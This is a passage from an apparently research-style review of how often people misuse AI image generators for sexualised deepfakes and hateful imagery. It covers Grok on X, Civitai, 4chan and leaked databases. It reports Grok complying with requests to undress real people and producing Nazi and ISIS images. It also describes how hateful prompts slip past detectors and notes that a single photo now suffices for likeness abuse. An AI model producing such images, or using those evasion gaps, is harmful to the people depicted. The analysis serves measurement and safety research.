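The 3% and 65% figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the restrictions removed 95% of the abuse. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user had asked for sexualised imagery, the person appeared to be real and Grok had complied. They would not have counted the holiday photo with the passer-by removed, or an invented woman in a swimsuit. The same test would have given a figure below 65% for the first week of January, perhaps far below it.

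The only like-for-like comparison comes from AI Forensics, which found that the share of images with minimal attire fell from 53% to under 10%, a reduction of more than 80%. Abuse may have fallen by more or less than that. For example, if users who wanted bikinis got transparent dresses instead, the detector might have recorded an improvement where there was none. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell.

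Someone could close this gap by applying their labelling rules to images from early January. AI Forensics has 20,000 images from that period, collected without a content filter. It would need to match each image to the user's request and the original photograph. Some of those will no longer be available, but even a few hundred complete cases would give a usable starting rate.

Shares of images also don't show how the number of images changed. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok were requests for a picture. In February and March, only 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected contained a picture from Grok. The first figure counts requests and the second counts results, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a tenfold gap suggests that the paywall had greatly reduced image-making on X. If it reduced ordinary and abusive requests by the same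 proportion, the abusive share of images would stay the same even though the number of victims fell a great deal.

Three percent of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days around New Year would be about 130,000. The number for February and March would be much lower if far fewer images were posted then, but Fontana and colleagues capped the number of conversations they collected each day, so their sample doesn't show how many were posted.

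### The standalone app and website

The January restrictions covered Grok's account on X, but Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X, and the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. This content was much more explicit than the images on X.

That majority is weak evidence of how people typically use the app. Grok's creations there are private by default, so outsiders see only what users share. People who share pornographic videos may differ greatly from people who ask for a birthday card. AI Forensics also doesn't separate real people from invented ones in the total, although it did find deepfakes of politicians and images that appeared to show minors.

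Reporters kept finding sexualised images of real people through the spring and summer. In April, an NBC News review found dozens that users had posted on X in the previous month, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI under fire*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) summarised an investigation by *WIRED* in June. Its reporters went through hundreds of public links to creations on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including celebrities and a politician. Some were obviously animated and others looked like photographs. The site hid the dates, so it was hard to tell how many were made after January, but some had appeared on X only days earlier.

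"Dozens out of hundreds" doesn't give a reliable percentage, because the links were a selection of what people had chosen to make public, and nobody knows how much private material there was for each link. The investigation does establish that users could still find and share such images five months after X's promise. xAI didn't answer *WIRED*'s questions, but the material soon disappeared from the site.

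*WIRED* also tried some of the prompts on other companies' systems. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Google's Gemini rejected one and fulfilled another. So the material on Grok's website partly reflects what Grok allowed, and a similar search of a stricter service would find less even if its users wanted the same things.

Researchers told *WIRED* that the filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters. These complaints are useful evidence because they come from people who tried and failed, but they don't show how many others succeeded.

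The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded on 11 June that xAI and X had launched the tool without proper safeguards and had broken the country's privacy law. The companies disagreed. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, accepted that the number of images had fallen. But the companies had refused to suspend the tool while they fixed it, and his office found that they had not shown that their new safeguards worked. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that in July xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

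## How often do people ask for hateful or extremist imagery?

People seem to ask for hateful or extremist images far less often than for sexual ones, but the evidence is too limited to give a reliable base rate. The prompt corpora give only upper limits on what one text detector flagged, and the 4chan and Grok evidence consists of small samples and examples. Detectors are also much worse at recognising hate than nudity, so the counts are low partly because detectors miss hateful content.

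### Scores without percentages

Zheng and colleagues ran the Detoxify classifier on prompts from Artbreeder, and Guo and colleagues ran it on prompts from Civitai. One of its scores, "identity attack", estimates how likely a text is to attack people for belonging to a group. Both teams published these scores as charts and gave no percentages.

Guo and colleagues' safety filter, though, removed only 2.7% of the distinct prompts. If it used all six Detoxify scores, as the paper's wording suggests, at most 2.7% of the prompts scored above its cut-off of 0.2 for identity attack. The real figure is probably much lower, since sexual prompts must account for much of the 2.7%. The equivalent upper limit for Pika's video prompts is 0.5%, though Pika's own filter had already rejected some prompts.

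These limits apply only to what Detoxify flagged. Setting limits on what people requested would require knowing the share of hateful image prompts that Detoxify catches, which neither Zheng and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report. Calculating that share for Artbreeder would require the full dataset, which Zheng and colleagues share on request, because a safety model removed suspect images from the 5-million version.

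### Examples from 4chan and Grok

Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, collected about 900 images from places where hateful images should be easiest to find. Most came from an X account known for material from 4chan's far-right politics board, and the rest came from threads on that board about "memetic warfare". The collection ran from April to July 2024 and included 66 distinct images that they identified as AI-generated. Of these, 19 (28.8%) had racist elements, 19 (28.8%) had antisemitic content and 6 (9.1%) had Nazi imagery.

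One image could belong to several of these categories, so between 29% and 67% of the AI images fell into at least one. Even here, at least a third fell into none of the three. Some were political satire, and a few were harmless memes, such as a cartoon frog dressed as a knight.

The sample is too small and too selective to support a base rate. Even if the 66 images had been a random sample, the true share of racist images could have been anywhere from about 19% to 41%. But the sample wasn't random, because whoever ran the X account chose what to post. The percentages also describe published images, not requests.

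Two later projects drew test material from the same board. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) collected 792 images in early March 2026 and kept 35 that two annotators both considered hateful. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) went through 4,151 posts from later that month and kept 64 hateful stories. These proportions are not rates of AI misuse, because neither project limited its collection to AI-generated material. Both also applied narrow criteria. *AnimalFarm*, for instance, dropped images whose message depended mainly on text.

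Among the images that Grok, a mainstream service, posted on X around New Year 2026, Bouchaud found Nazi flags, SS insignia, pictures of Adolf Hitler, and propaganda for the Islamic State group (ISIS), including images of executions. The report gives examples but no count. Bouchaud's automated check of the 20,000 images covered the people in them but not symbols.

One more question, about whether each image contained extremist symbols, would have produced a rate. If 20 of the 20,000 images had contained them, the estimate would have been 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.15%. That would have been precise enough to show that such images were hundreds of times rarer than images of people in minimal attire, which made up 53%.

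The requests Bouchaud describes were plainly worded. One user told Grok to "Replace the Reich flag with the ISIS flag", which even a simple text filter could have caught. Another asked Grok to put a teenager in an SS uniform after she, a stranger to the user, posted a picture of herself. That request is both likeness abuse and extremist imagery, so a count would need to let one request belong to both categories.

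### High percentages from laboratory tests

In several experiments, image generators produced hateful pictures in a large share of attempts. Researchers wrote or selected the prompts in every experiment, so the results show what the generators can do, not what the public asks for.

In an early example, *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), Qu and colleagues tested image generators on prompts from 4chan and from Lexica, a search engine for AI images. They also tried to turn existing hateful memes into versions aimed at a particular person or community. When they used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, 24% of the results were hateful variants that kept features of both the original meme and the target.

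Newer systems comply more often. In Chu and colleagues' tests, 88% of requests produced a hateful image. Leng and colleagues asked five systems for picture sequences that told a hateful story, and each system succeeded in more than 80% of the sequences it completed.

These results make it less likely that hateful images are scarce in public galleries simply because generators refuse to draw them. But a generator can accept a hateful prompt and still not produce a hateful image. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, switched off the safety filters of five downloadable generators and gave them prompts that promoted hatred. Annotators considered only 46% of the resulting images hateful. A researcher who counted hateful images would therefore have missed more than half of these requests, even if they had identified every such image.

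### Where the hate is

Text detectors may miss hateful prompts more easily than sexual ones, which usually have to mention a body, an act or a state of undress. A prompt for a hateful image may not need a slur, and sometimes it need not mention the group it attacks. Nazi propaganda depicted Jewish people as rats and octopuses, and Chu and colleagues show recent TikTok posts that use apes to mock Black people. A prompt for an image like these may mention only an animal and some props.

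Hateful meaning can also come from combining images. Leng and colleagues reproduce two illustrations from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Either scene could pass as ordinary, and the antisemitic accusation appears only when a reader sees both.

Users can also add the hateful part after generating the image. Gaba and De Cristofaro found that text laid over AI images often included slurs or coded extremist language. If a user added that text in an ordinary photo editor, the prompt log would contain only a request for a harmless background, and no detector could find the hate in it.

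Checking the image itself helps, but detectors still miss many hateful images. Chu and colleagues tested five detectors on 4,370 hateful images in which animals or a toy character stood in for people. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 74%, and the worst, a specialised safety model, caught 28%. The researchers left out two commercial moderation tools because they did so badly in a preliminary test. Those two tools had flagged none of 30 hateful images that showed people, so the animals can't have been the only problem.

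Hateful picture sequences were even harder to detect. The specialised safety models that Leng and colleagues tested caught at most 35% of them, and a general-purpose model caught 67.5%.

### Hate and nudity compared

Giakoumoglou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between hateful and sexual content. They used a language model to rewrite news captions into five kinds of harmful prompt, including hateful and sexual ones, then generated images from both the original and rewritten captions. Eight annotators labelled 1,500 of the images, with at least four votes on each. They then ran three moderation tools on the same images.

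| Tool | Sexual content: precision | Sexual content: recall | Hate: precision | Hate: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 65% | 71% | 100% | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 98% | 30% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 10% | 20% | 22% | 56% |

Rekognition wrongly flags about as many images as sexual as it misses, so its flags would give roughly the right total. But it flagged only about one in fifteen hateful images. Its estimated recall for hate ranges from 3.9% to 10.2%, so the true number of hateful images could be 10 to 26 times the number of flags.

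The other two results, from OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma, are harder to interpret because neither tool had a specific category for hate in images, so the researchers counted a flag in any category. OpenAI's 4% therefore mostly reflects the missing category. This still matters for the earlier estimates, because researchers have used OpenAI's tool to measure misuse on Civitai and could not have expected it to find hateful images.

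ShieldGemma flagged 56% of the hateful images, but that figure overstates how well it worked. Only 22% of the images it flagged were hateful, not much more than if it had flagged images at random, since about 16% of all the labelled images were hateful.

The tools look somewhat worse than they are because the annotators' labels counted an image as hateful even if its average rating was only "mild". According to the published breakdown, about 57% of the hateful images were rated mild, compared with 31% of the sexual ones. Still, a tool that caught every hateful image except the mild ones would have had a recall of 43%, far above Rekognition's 7%.

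The annotators also agreed less about hate than about sexual content, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.85 respectively. One image they disagreed on showed a rally with British flags, which some people might see as ordinary patriotism and others as a call to exclude foreigners. All eight annotators were Greek, and annotators from another country might have classified some images differently.

In the full set of generated images, Rekognition flagged about 7% of those made from hateful prompts, on average across the five generators. A researcher using this tool to estimate how often people request hateful images could therefore report a rate of about 7% even if every request to a service were hateful.

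Rekognition's perfect precision in the test might not hold elsewhere, since it is based on only about 17 flagged images. Rekognition also flagged about 0.06% of the images made from ordinary news captions. If those were false alarms, only about one in ten of its flags would be correct on a site where 0.1% of the images were hateful.

### Are hateful requests rare, or do detectors miss them?

If hateful requests are rare, people reading a random sample of prompts should find few of them, a better detector should barely change the count, and most cases should come from a few communities. If the numbers are low mainly because detection is poor, people should find many hateful requests among the prompts that no tool flagged, the count should vary severalfold between detectors, and hateful images should turn up throughout ordinary galleries.

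DiffusionDB comes closest to that first test. Its annotators marked about 16 of 1,000 unflagged prompts as NSFW. If they counted hateful prompts as NSFW, at most about 1.6% of the unflagged prompts were hateful, or 2.6% allowing for sampling error. But the annotators may have been thinking mainly of nudity, and people on that moderated server had reason to avoid hateful prompts.

Poor detection could hide many hateful prompts, but probably not enough to make them as common as sexual ones. If Detoxify misses hateful prompts as often as Rekognition misses hateful images, Pika's limit of 0.5% would rise to about 7%. That would be a serious amount of abuse, but still far below the 27% of Civitai prompts that OpenAI's tool flagged as NSFW.

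The Grok requests were plainly worded, which is also evidence against the idea that text detectors miss nearly all hateful requests. People have little reason to disguise a request when the service fulfills it anyway. However, Bouchaud's examples may have been the easiest to notice.

Measured rates of hateful content on general-purpose services are lower than those of sexual content, probably mostly because fewer people ask for hateful content. But poor detection also makes the measured rates of hate too low by an unknown factor, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a service has no problem.

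Better detectors should make a proper count practical. Chu and colleagues had a model describe each image, rewrite the description with people in place of the animals, and judge the rewritten scene. This method caught 92.7% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. At those error rates, a set of 20,000 images with 20 hateful ones would produce about 35 flags, which one person could check in an hour. However, the harmless test images were mostly everyday scenes, so real galleries with war films and political cartoons would probably produce more false alarms.

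### A few images can reach millions

Even an accurate count of requests would be a poor measure of how many people see hateful images. Someone may request a sexual picture only for private use, but propaganda is meant to spread, and one picture can reach thousands of people who never use an image generator. The TikTok posts that Chu and colleagues show each had between 820,000 and 3.9 million views.

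On a hypothetical service where users publish 10 million images that get 50 views each, one more image with 3.9 million views would make up about one ten-millionth of the images but nearly 0.8% of the views. A researcher who sampled 20,000 images at random would almost certainly miss it. They would be much more likely to find it if they weighted each image by its views, as Pinterest does. However, the TikTok examples are hand-picked, and most hateful images probably reach far fewer people.

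## Who is targeted, and how many people do the asking?

In every source that reports gender, at least four in five targets are women. The share of targets who are famous varies far more between sources. Most deepfake models on Civitai depict celebrities, while about three quarters of the requests on one 4chan board in early 2026 were for people whom software didn't recognise as famous. A small group of users makes a large share of the requests, but many more users appear in the data only once.

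### Mostly women

The best earlier comparison is *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, by Catherine Han and colleagues, about a website for sexual deepfakes of celebrities. In November 2023 the site hosted about 43,000 videos with 1.5 billion views. The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and accounted for over 95% of the videos.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Women | How famous |
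|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, MrDeepFakes | 1,942 people | 95% | 14% fell below the site's own definition of a celebrity |
| Hawkins and colleagues, two model hubs | 2,081 deepfake models | 96% | Not measured |
| Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai | 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models | 97% | 46 film and TV, 25 music, 14 adult performers, 13 internet personalities, 2 other |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Civitai | 323 bounties for real people | 89% (289) | Mostly actors |
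| Fontana and colleagues, Grok on X | About 1,820 targets in confirmed conversations | 81% feminine-presenting | 23% private individuals |
| Cui and colleagues, 4chan | 24,105 images and videos | Not reported | 56% not recognised as famous |

The lower share of women on Grok is probably real, because the model's labels for the targets' gender presentation matched those of human annotators 99.5% of the time. The share may be lower partly because Grok's users were replying to posts on X, where male politicians and businessmen attract a lot of attention. Donald Trump was a target in 20 conversations, and Elon Musk was also among the people targeted most often. But politicians made up only 5% of the targets, so they can't account for most of the 19% who were men.

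The 23% for private individuals is much less reliable. The model assigned the right public role to only 52% of a test sample, and two human annotators often disagreed (kappa 0.44). Most of the model's mistakes were among private individuals, content creators and "other", which together made up 64.5% of targets. Fontana and colleagues call their figure conservative because some private individuals were classified as content creators or "other". But the opposite mistake would make the figure too high, and the paper doesn't report which was more common.

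### The 4chan study

Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 threads, containing 80,366 posts, from 4chan's board for adult requests. The threads cover the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026. People post a photograph and ask for a sexual version, and users known as "wizards" make it.

The researchers watched a random sample of 200 videos, judged over 98% of them to be AI-generated sexual content, and then included all 8,203 videos in their count. For still images, they used three detectors in turn. The first discarded anything that wasn't sexual, including most of the photographs attached to requests. The second, a commercial tool, identified 13,539 images as AI-generated. It tends to miss photographs in which only the clothing has changed, because the rest of the picture is genuine, so the researchers trained a third detector to look for undressing among the images the second had classified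 as real. This found another 2,363, bringing the total to 24,105 videos and images.

The third detector had the least testing. It made no mistakes on 42 images, but if half of those were unaltered photographs, that result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 16%. Some of the 2,363 items may therefore be unaltered nude photographs. The 2,363 are only a tenth of all items, so this wouldn't change the overall results much.

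Of all the items, 55.8% showed someone the researchers classed as a non-celebrity. The share was higher for videos (60.3%) than for images (53.5%).

They also used a language model to count requests. It read each post along with the first post in its thread and identified 16,876 requests, 12,615 for non-celebrities and 4,261 for celebrities, a ratio of almost three to one. The model was right about 95% of a sample of 200 posts, but because only a fifth of posts are requests, even a 5% error rate could inflate the count considerably. If every mistake were a false alarm, about 4,000 of the 16,876 wouldn't be requests. Even if all of those had been in the non-celebrity group, non-celebrities would still account for two thirds of the remaining requests.

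About 23% of requests got a result, judging by whether face-matching software found the same person in an AI-generated item in the same thread. The rate was slightly higher for celebrities (25%) than for others (22%). The true rates are probably higher, since the software needs a clear view of the face.

### How the researchers decided who was famous

The study's definition of a celebrity includes anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform, but the study doesn't describe checking follower counts. The researchers had Google's Gemini model judge from the picture. One copy of Gemini saw only the face and either named the person or answered "Unknown". A second copy saw the whole picture and checked the first answer. Its instructions listed good lighting and a clean background as signs of a celebrity, and a messy background as a sign of an ordinary person. Both copies were told to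 name a celebrity only when confident. Someone with 50,000 followers who films herself in her bedroom could easily be counted as a non-celebrity.

This method was right on 88 of 100 hand-labelled images. At that error rate, the true share of non-celebrity items could range from about 44%, if every error was a celebrity Gemini missed, to about 68%, if every error was an ordinary person mistaken for a celebrity. The cautious instructions make missed celebrities more likely, so the 55.8% is probably somewhat too high.

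Invented people are a separate source of error, because Gemini would also answer "Unknown" to a picture of a woman who doesn't exist, and the study would count her as a non-celebrity target. Requests are less vulnerable to this than finished items, because the requester usually attaches an ordinary photograph of the person. They are therefore better evidence that most of the board's users wanted pictures of people who aren't famous. Even if the same 12% error applied to requests, and every error counted a celebrity as a non-celebrity, non-celebrities would still make up about 63%.

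Cui and colleagues conclude that users mostly target people in their own social circles, but Gemini would also fail to recognize a stranger with a small Instagram account. Some direct evidence supports their view. Some wizards asked requesters to give the woman's name and explain how they knew her. An analyst quoted in ISD's *4chan as origin point for dissemination of non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026) found many requests about "family members, friends, colleagues, bosses". Neither source includes a count of such requests.

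The wizards' rules also affected what people asked for. Six of the ten most active wizards opened threads with conditions, and at least one refused all celebrity requests. The five threads with the most requests all belonged to active wizards. Part of the three-to-one ratio may therefore reflect what wizards were willing to make.

### Did the targets change, or the website?

Cui and colleagues describe a large rise in the share of targets who are not celebrities, from 4.7% "in prior studies" to 55.8%. The 4.7% appears only in their abstract, without a source. The nearest figure from Han and colleagues is 14%, or 271 of the 1,942 people they looked up. The 4.7% may come from a misreading of the MrDeepFakes paper, whose introduction describes 95.3% of targets as "women actors and musicians". That would leave 4.7% for everyone else, but the paper's results show that 95.3% is the share of targets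 who were women.

The 14% isn't directly comparable with the 55.8% either. MrDeepFakes required a celebrity to have at least 100,000 Instagram followers, for example, ten times the threshold in the 4chan study. The 14% is also a share of people, while the 55.8% is a share of items. The 4chan items showed 2,700 different celebrities, about four items each. Nobody counted how many different non-celebrities were shown, but if they averaged two items each, they would make up 71% of the people targeted.

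The lower share of non-celebrity targets on MrDeepFakes is weak evidence of lower demand, because the site banned deepfakes of people who weren't celebrities and the 4chan board didn't. Moderators enforced the ban poorly, and two uploaders posted over 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had few or no followers. In a sample of 263 paid requests, eight buyers said openly that their target was not a celebrity. One wanted a video of his partner and later thanked the seller for making it from "just a few photos". He may have had her consent, but nobody seems to have checked. Quartz, reporting on a 2019 study by the company Deeptrace, had already seen a similar paid request on a deepfake forum.

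So demand for pictures of private people is older than the current tools, and these two studies can't show how much it has grown. Comparing the same board at different times would be a better test. For *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected 496,531 posts from 4chan's adult requests board between November 2024 and September 2025. Classifying the requests in those posts by the method Cui and colleagues used would show whether the share targeting non-celebrities was already near 75%.

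### From thousands of photographs to one

There is a good technical reason to expect a real shift. Guides on MrDeepFakes advised collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face, from many angles and with many expressions. Film stars have left that much material online, but most people haven't. A LoRA adapter needs about 20 photographs, and an editing model needs one. (Some tools that worked from a single picture existed by 2023, but MrDeepFakes users complained about their quality on difficult scenes.)

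The 4chan data fit this explanation. Stable Diffusion XL, the model with the most adapters shared on the board, produced 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities but 18% of those of other people. For video, where users usually animate one photograph, the leading model's shares were much closer, at 61% for celebrities and 71% for other people.

Model hubs give a misleading impression of who is targeted. Users of the 4chan board linked to 864 sexual adapters that each reproduced one person, and 98.6% of these were of famous women. But three quarters of the requests on the same board were for people who weren't famous, and counting only the adapters would have missed nearly all of them. Hawkins and colleagues did find at least one "Celebrity" model of an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

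Surveys can reach people whom hub data leave out. In a March 2025 survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn, cited by Indicator, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. That would be about a million teenagers. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, it would be more than ten times the 8,243 people whom Wagner and Cetinic identified from Civitai's adapters.

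### Measuring concentration

If a handful of people make most of the requests, banning them would do a lot of good. Ghosh and colleagues used a Lorenz curve to measure how concentrated Civitai's bounties were among requesters. They ranked requesters from most to least active and plotted the share of bounties that came from the top 1%, the top 2%, and so on. If everyone had posted the same number, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The larger the share posted by a few people, the further the curve rises above the diagonal.

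The Gini coefficient turns the curve into one number, equal to twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. If requester *i* posted *x*ᵢ bounties and there are *n* requesters, then

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ)

*G* is the average difference between the bounty counts of two randomly chosen requesters, divided by twice the average count. It is 0 when everyone posts equally and approaches 1 when one person posts nearly everything. Suppose four people post one bounty each and a fifth posts six. The average difference is 1.6 (counting the cases where the same person is chosen twice) and the average count is 2, so *G* is 1.6 / (2 × 2) = 0.4.

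| Type of bounty | Gini coefficient | Share posted by the top 20% of requesters |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW | 0.37 | 49% |
| Safe for work | 0.41 | 53% |
| Real person's likeness | 0.45 | 56% |

Requests for real people were the most concentrated, but not by much. The row for real people covers only 323 bounties, so a few very active requesters could account for the difference. These bounties also appear in one of the other two rows.

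The maximum for these coefficients is below 1 because everyone in the data posted at least once, which may make them look low. If people average *m* requests each, *G* can't exceed 1 − 1/*m*, so the maximum is 0.5 when the average is two.

### A busy few and many occasional users

Uploads of deepfake tools seem to be at least as concentrated among a few people as requests for them. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded Civitai's 34,439 "Celebrity" models. One user had uploaded 975 models, while about half of the uploaders (1,397) had shared just one each. These counts imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.47. The real coefficient must be higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone between those two extremes uploaded the same number of models.

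MrDeepFakes had a similar split. About a third of its 1,880 uploaders (657 people) posted over 95% of the videos, while more than 90% of the 707 buyers made only one public request. Some of those buyers probably arranged later purchases privately.

On 4chan, 61 named wizards who had each posted at least five items produced 20.7% of the material. The most active one posted 780 items. But 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so nobody knows how many people made the other 79%, or whether the 16,876 requests came from hundreds of people or thousands. Other parts of the site have the same problem. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied threads on another board, where only about 4% of posts came from named users.

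Forums with user accounts suggest that many people are involved. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted 12,151 people who had posted images or videos in one forum's section for fakes and deepfakes, over six times as many as had uploaded to MrDeepFakes. The section allows only targets who meet a test of fame, so it would also miss most private targets.

Grok provides the best data on who asks, because X users have accounts. Of the 839 users behind the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 669 had one case each. The other 170 had 857 of the 1,526 cases (56.2%), including 309 from nine users. These counts put the Gini coefficient for cases per user between 0.39 and 0.45, similar to the coefficient for the bounties.

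The 669 people who appear to have asked only once may have asked more often, because the researchers collected only a sample of Grok's conversations. If everyone who made abusive requests made five, and the sample caught a random tenth of all conversations, about 80% of the people in the data would appear to have asked once. That is almost exactly the share Fontana and colleagues found. The true sampling rate is unknown, and the nine heaviest users show that people varied widely in how many requests they made, but the count of repeat requesters is certainly too low.

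If X had banned each of the 839 users immediately after their first confirmed case, and none had returned with a new account, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The other 839 cases were first requests, which only a safeguard that checks every request could have stopped. The share prevented by bans could be higher in the full data, where more repeat requests would be visible.

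The most active users can also cause harm beyond the images they make. Requests on the 4chan board peaked when its busiest wizard opened new threads, and 17 of the 61 named wizards gave others practical advice on making the images. Removing the most active users might reduce both requests and the number of people who learn to make the images themselves. It would do less to stop a man who uses an editing tool once, on a photograph of a colleague.

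## What do the public datasets miss?

Most requests to image generators leave no public record, and the missing ones probably include much of the worst abuse. Statisticians call this coverage error, which occurs when part of the population has no chance of entering the sample. A better detector can't fix it, because a detector only classifies data that has already been collected.

Data from Civitai offer a rare way to estimate how much the public datasets miss. The site said it had detected 252,511 prompts seeking sexual images of children, or 0.027% of all requests (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, published for Thorn). That implies about 935 million requests in roughly nine months. Wagner and Cetinic counted 40.6 million images posted on Civitai over two years. Even if all of those images had come from the site's own generator in the same nine months, with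 one image per request, users would have posted the results of only about 4% of their requests.

### Requests that leave no trace

Home use is the hardest to observe. Invoke, which makes image software that people can use on its servers or run themselves, told Thorn that it could not collect figures from the self-run version. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, a commercial detector attributed about 42% of the AI-made sexual images to the Stable Diffusion family and two thirds of the videos to Wan, a downloadable video model. People can run both at home, but cloud services also offer them, so nobody knows how many of those prompts companies logged.

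Other requests go to private apps, bots and chat groups. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) drew on more than 100,000 posts from over 30 platforms, but few came from Telegram, Discord or WhatsApp, and none came from private channels.

The people who appear in public data are also unusual. Someone who wants to make a fake nude of one colleague has no reason to join an enthusiasts' Discord server or post in a gallery. Cui and colleagues add that images of private people are easy to overlook even when public, because they are spread across many targets, few users share them, and the press rarely covers them.

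Deletion removes more of the data, especially abusive pictures. People also never make some requests because they expect a refusal. ISD searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance and found over 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from late December to 11 January. It still found more than 33,000 in February, after X had restricted the tool, and more than 15,000 in March. Some users may have stopped asking because they learned it was pointless, and others because they lost interest or went elsewhere, but a log of requests looks the same in each case.

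### How a small channel can set the overall rate

Suppose every request goes through one of *k* channels, such as large hosted services, public forums or home computers. If channel *i* handles a share *w*ᵢ of all requests, and a fraction *r*ᵢ of its requests are abusive, the rate for the whole population is

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

where the shares add up to 1. Public datasets estimate some of the *r*ᵢ. They say almost nothing about the *w*ᵢ.

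The numbers in this table are invented.

| Channel | Share of all requests | Abusive share within the channel | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hosted services | 97% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| Public galleries and forums | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Private nudification tools | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |
| All requests | 100% | | 1.02% |

The smallest channel accounts for 88% of the abuse, so the overall rate is sensitive to uncertainty about that channel's share of requests. If it handles 0.2% of requests instead of 1%, with the difference going to the hosted services, the overall rate falls to 0.3%. If it handles 3%, the rate rises to 2.8%. The estimate varies more than ninefold between these cases, even if the abuse rate within each channel is measured correctly.

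If researchers know nothing about the rate in the unseen channels, they can still give limits. Call the unseen share of requests *u* and the rate in the measured part *m*. The unseen requests could all be harmless or all be abusive, so

(1 − *u*)*m* ≤ *r* ≤ (1 − *u*)*m* + *u*

The gap between the two limits is *u*, however large the dataset. On Civitai, about 80% of images posted in late 2024 were rated above PG and perhaps 96% of requests never led to a post, so the limits would be roughly 3% and 99%. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires evidence from outside the gallery.

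### Databases left open

Some of that evidence has come from security failures. The earliest useful case is GenNomis, a South Korean image service that left 93,485 files on the open internet without a password. In *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach*, Fowler (2025) reports that the files included logs of users' prompts with links to the resulting images. Nearly all the images in the limited sample that Fowler viewed were explicit, and some appeared to show children. Fowler also found ordinary photographs of what seemed to be real people, probably uploaded for face-swapping. The face-swap folder disappeared before Fowler alerted the company, and the whole database disappeared some days later.

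*Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (Fowler, December 2025) describes a larger case, with 1,099,985 files from MagicEdit, an app that is no longer available. Again, nearly all the files in a limited sample were pornographic.

Other leaks suggest that users target private individuals. Mashable's *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025) reports that an erotic chatbot and image generator exposed nearly two million images and videos, many of them showing private citizens. 404 Media, which broke the story, found that users had used ordinary women's yearbook photos to make pornography. These targets are more like those in the 4chan requests than the celebrities depicted by Civitai's adapters.

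These cases are good evidence that some private services have very high rates of sexual content, and that some of their users upload photographs of people they may know. They don't establish a rate of likeness abuse, because Fowler didn't draw a random sample and says the people shown may have consented. A folder of files also mixes uploads with results, so one request can leave several files. A high share of adult images is expected on a service that sells them, and it doesn't show how many people use the service.

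Leaks from broader services show how much the contents of a dataset depend on the service it came from. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor exposes nearly two million user* describes 8.27 million media files from a general-purpose video app. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* covers hundreds of millions of messages to a popular chatbot app, including questions about suicide and making methamphetamine. Neither report gives the share of requests that were abusive. Fox News' *AI girlfriend apps leak millions private chats* reports 43 million messages from two companion apps, where sexual conversation is much of the product and usually lawful.

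A random sample of 400 prompts from the GenNomis logs would have been enough to estimate the share seeking sexual images to within about five percentage points.

### Visitors and revenue

Traffic to nudification sites is one of the few clues to the size of the private channel. In 2023 the research company Graphika found that 34 providers received over 24 million unique visitors in a month. ISD found 40.1 million a month for 181 sites between December 2025 and March 2026.

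ISD's total is two thirds higher, but it covers five times as many sites, and the average per site fell from about 700,000 visitors to about 220,000. Both totals probably count a person once for each site they tried. Both are also estimates. ISD's figures come from SimilarWeb, which models traffic and had no figures for 21 of the sites.

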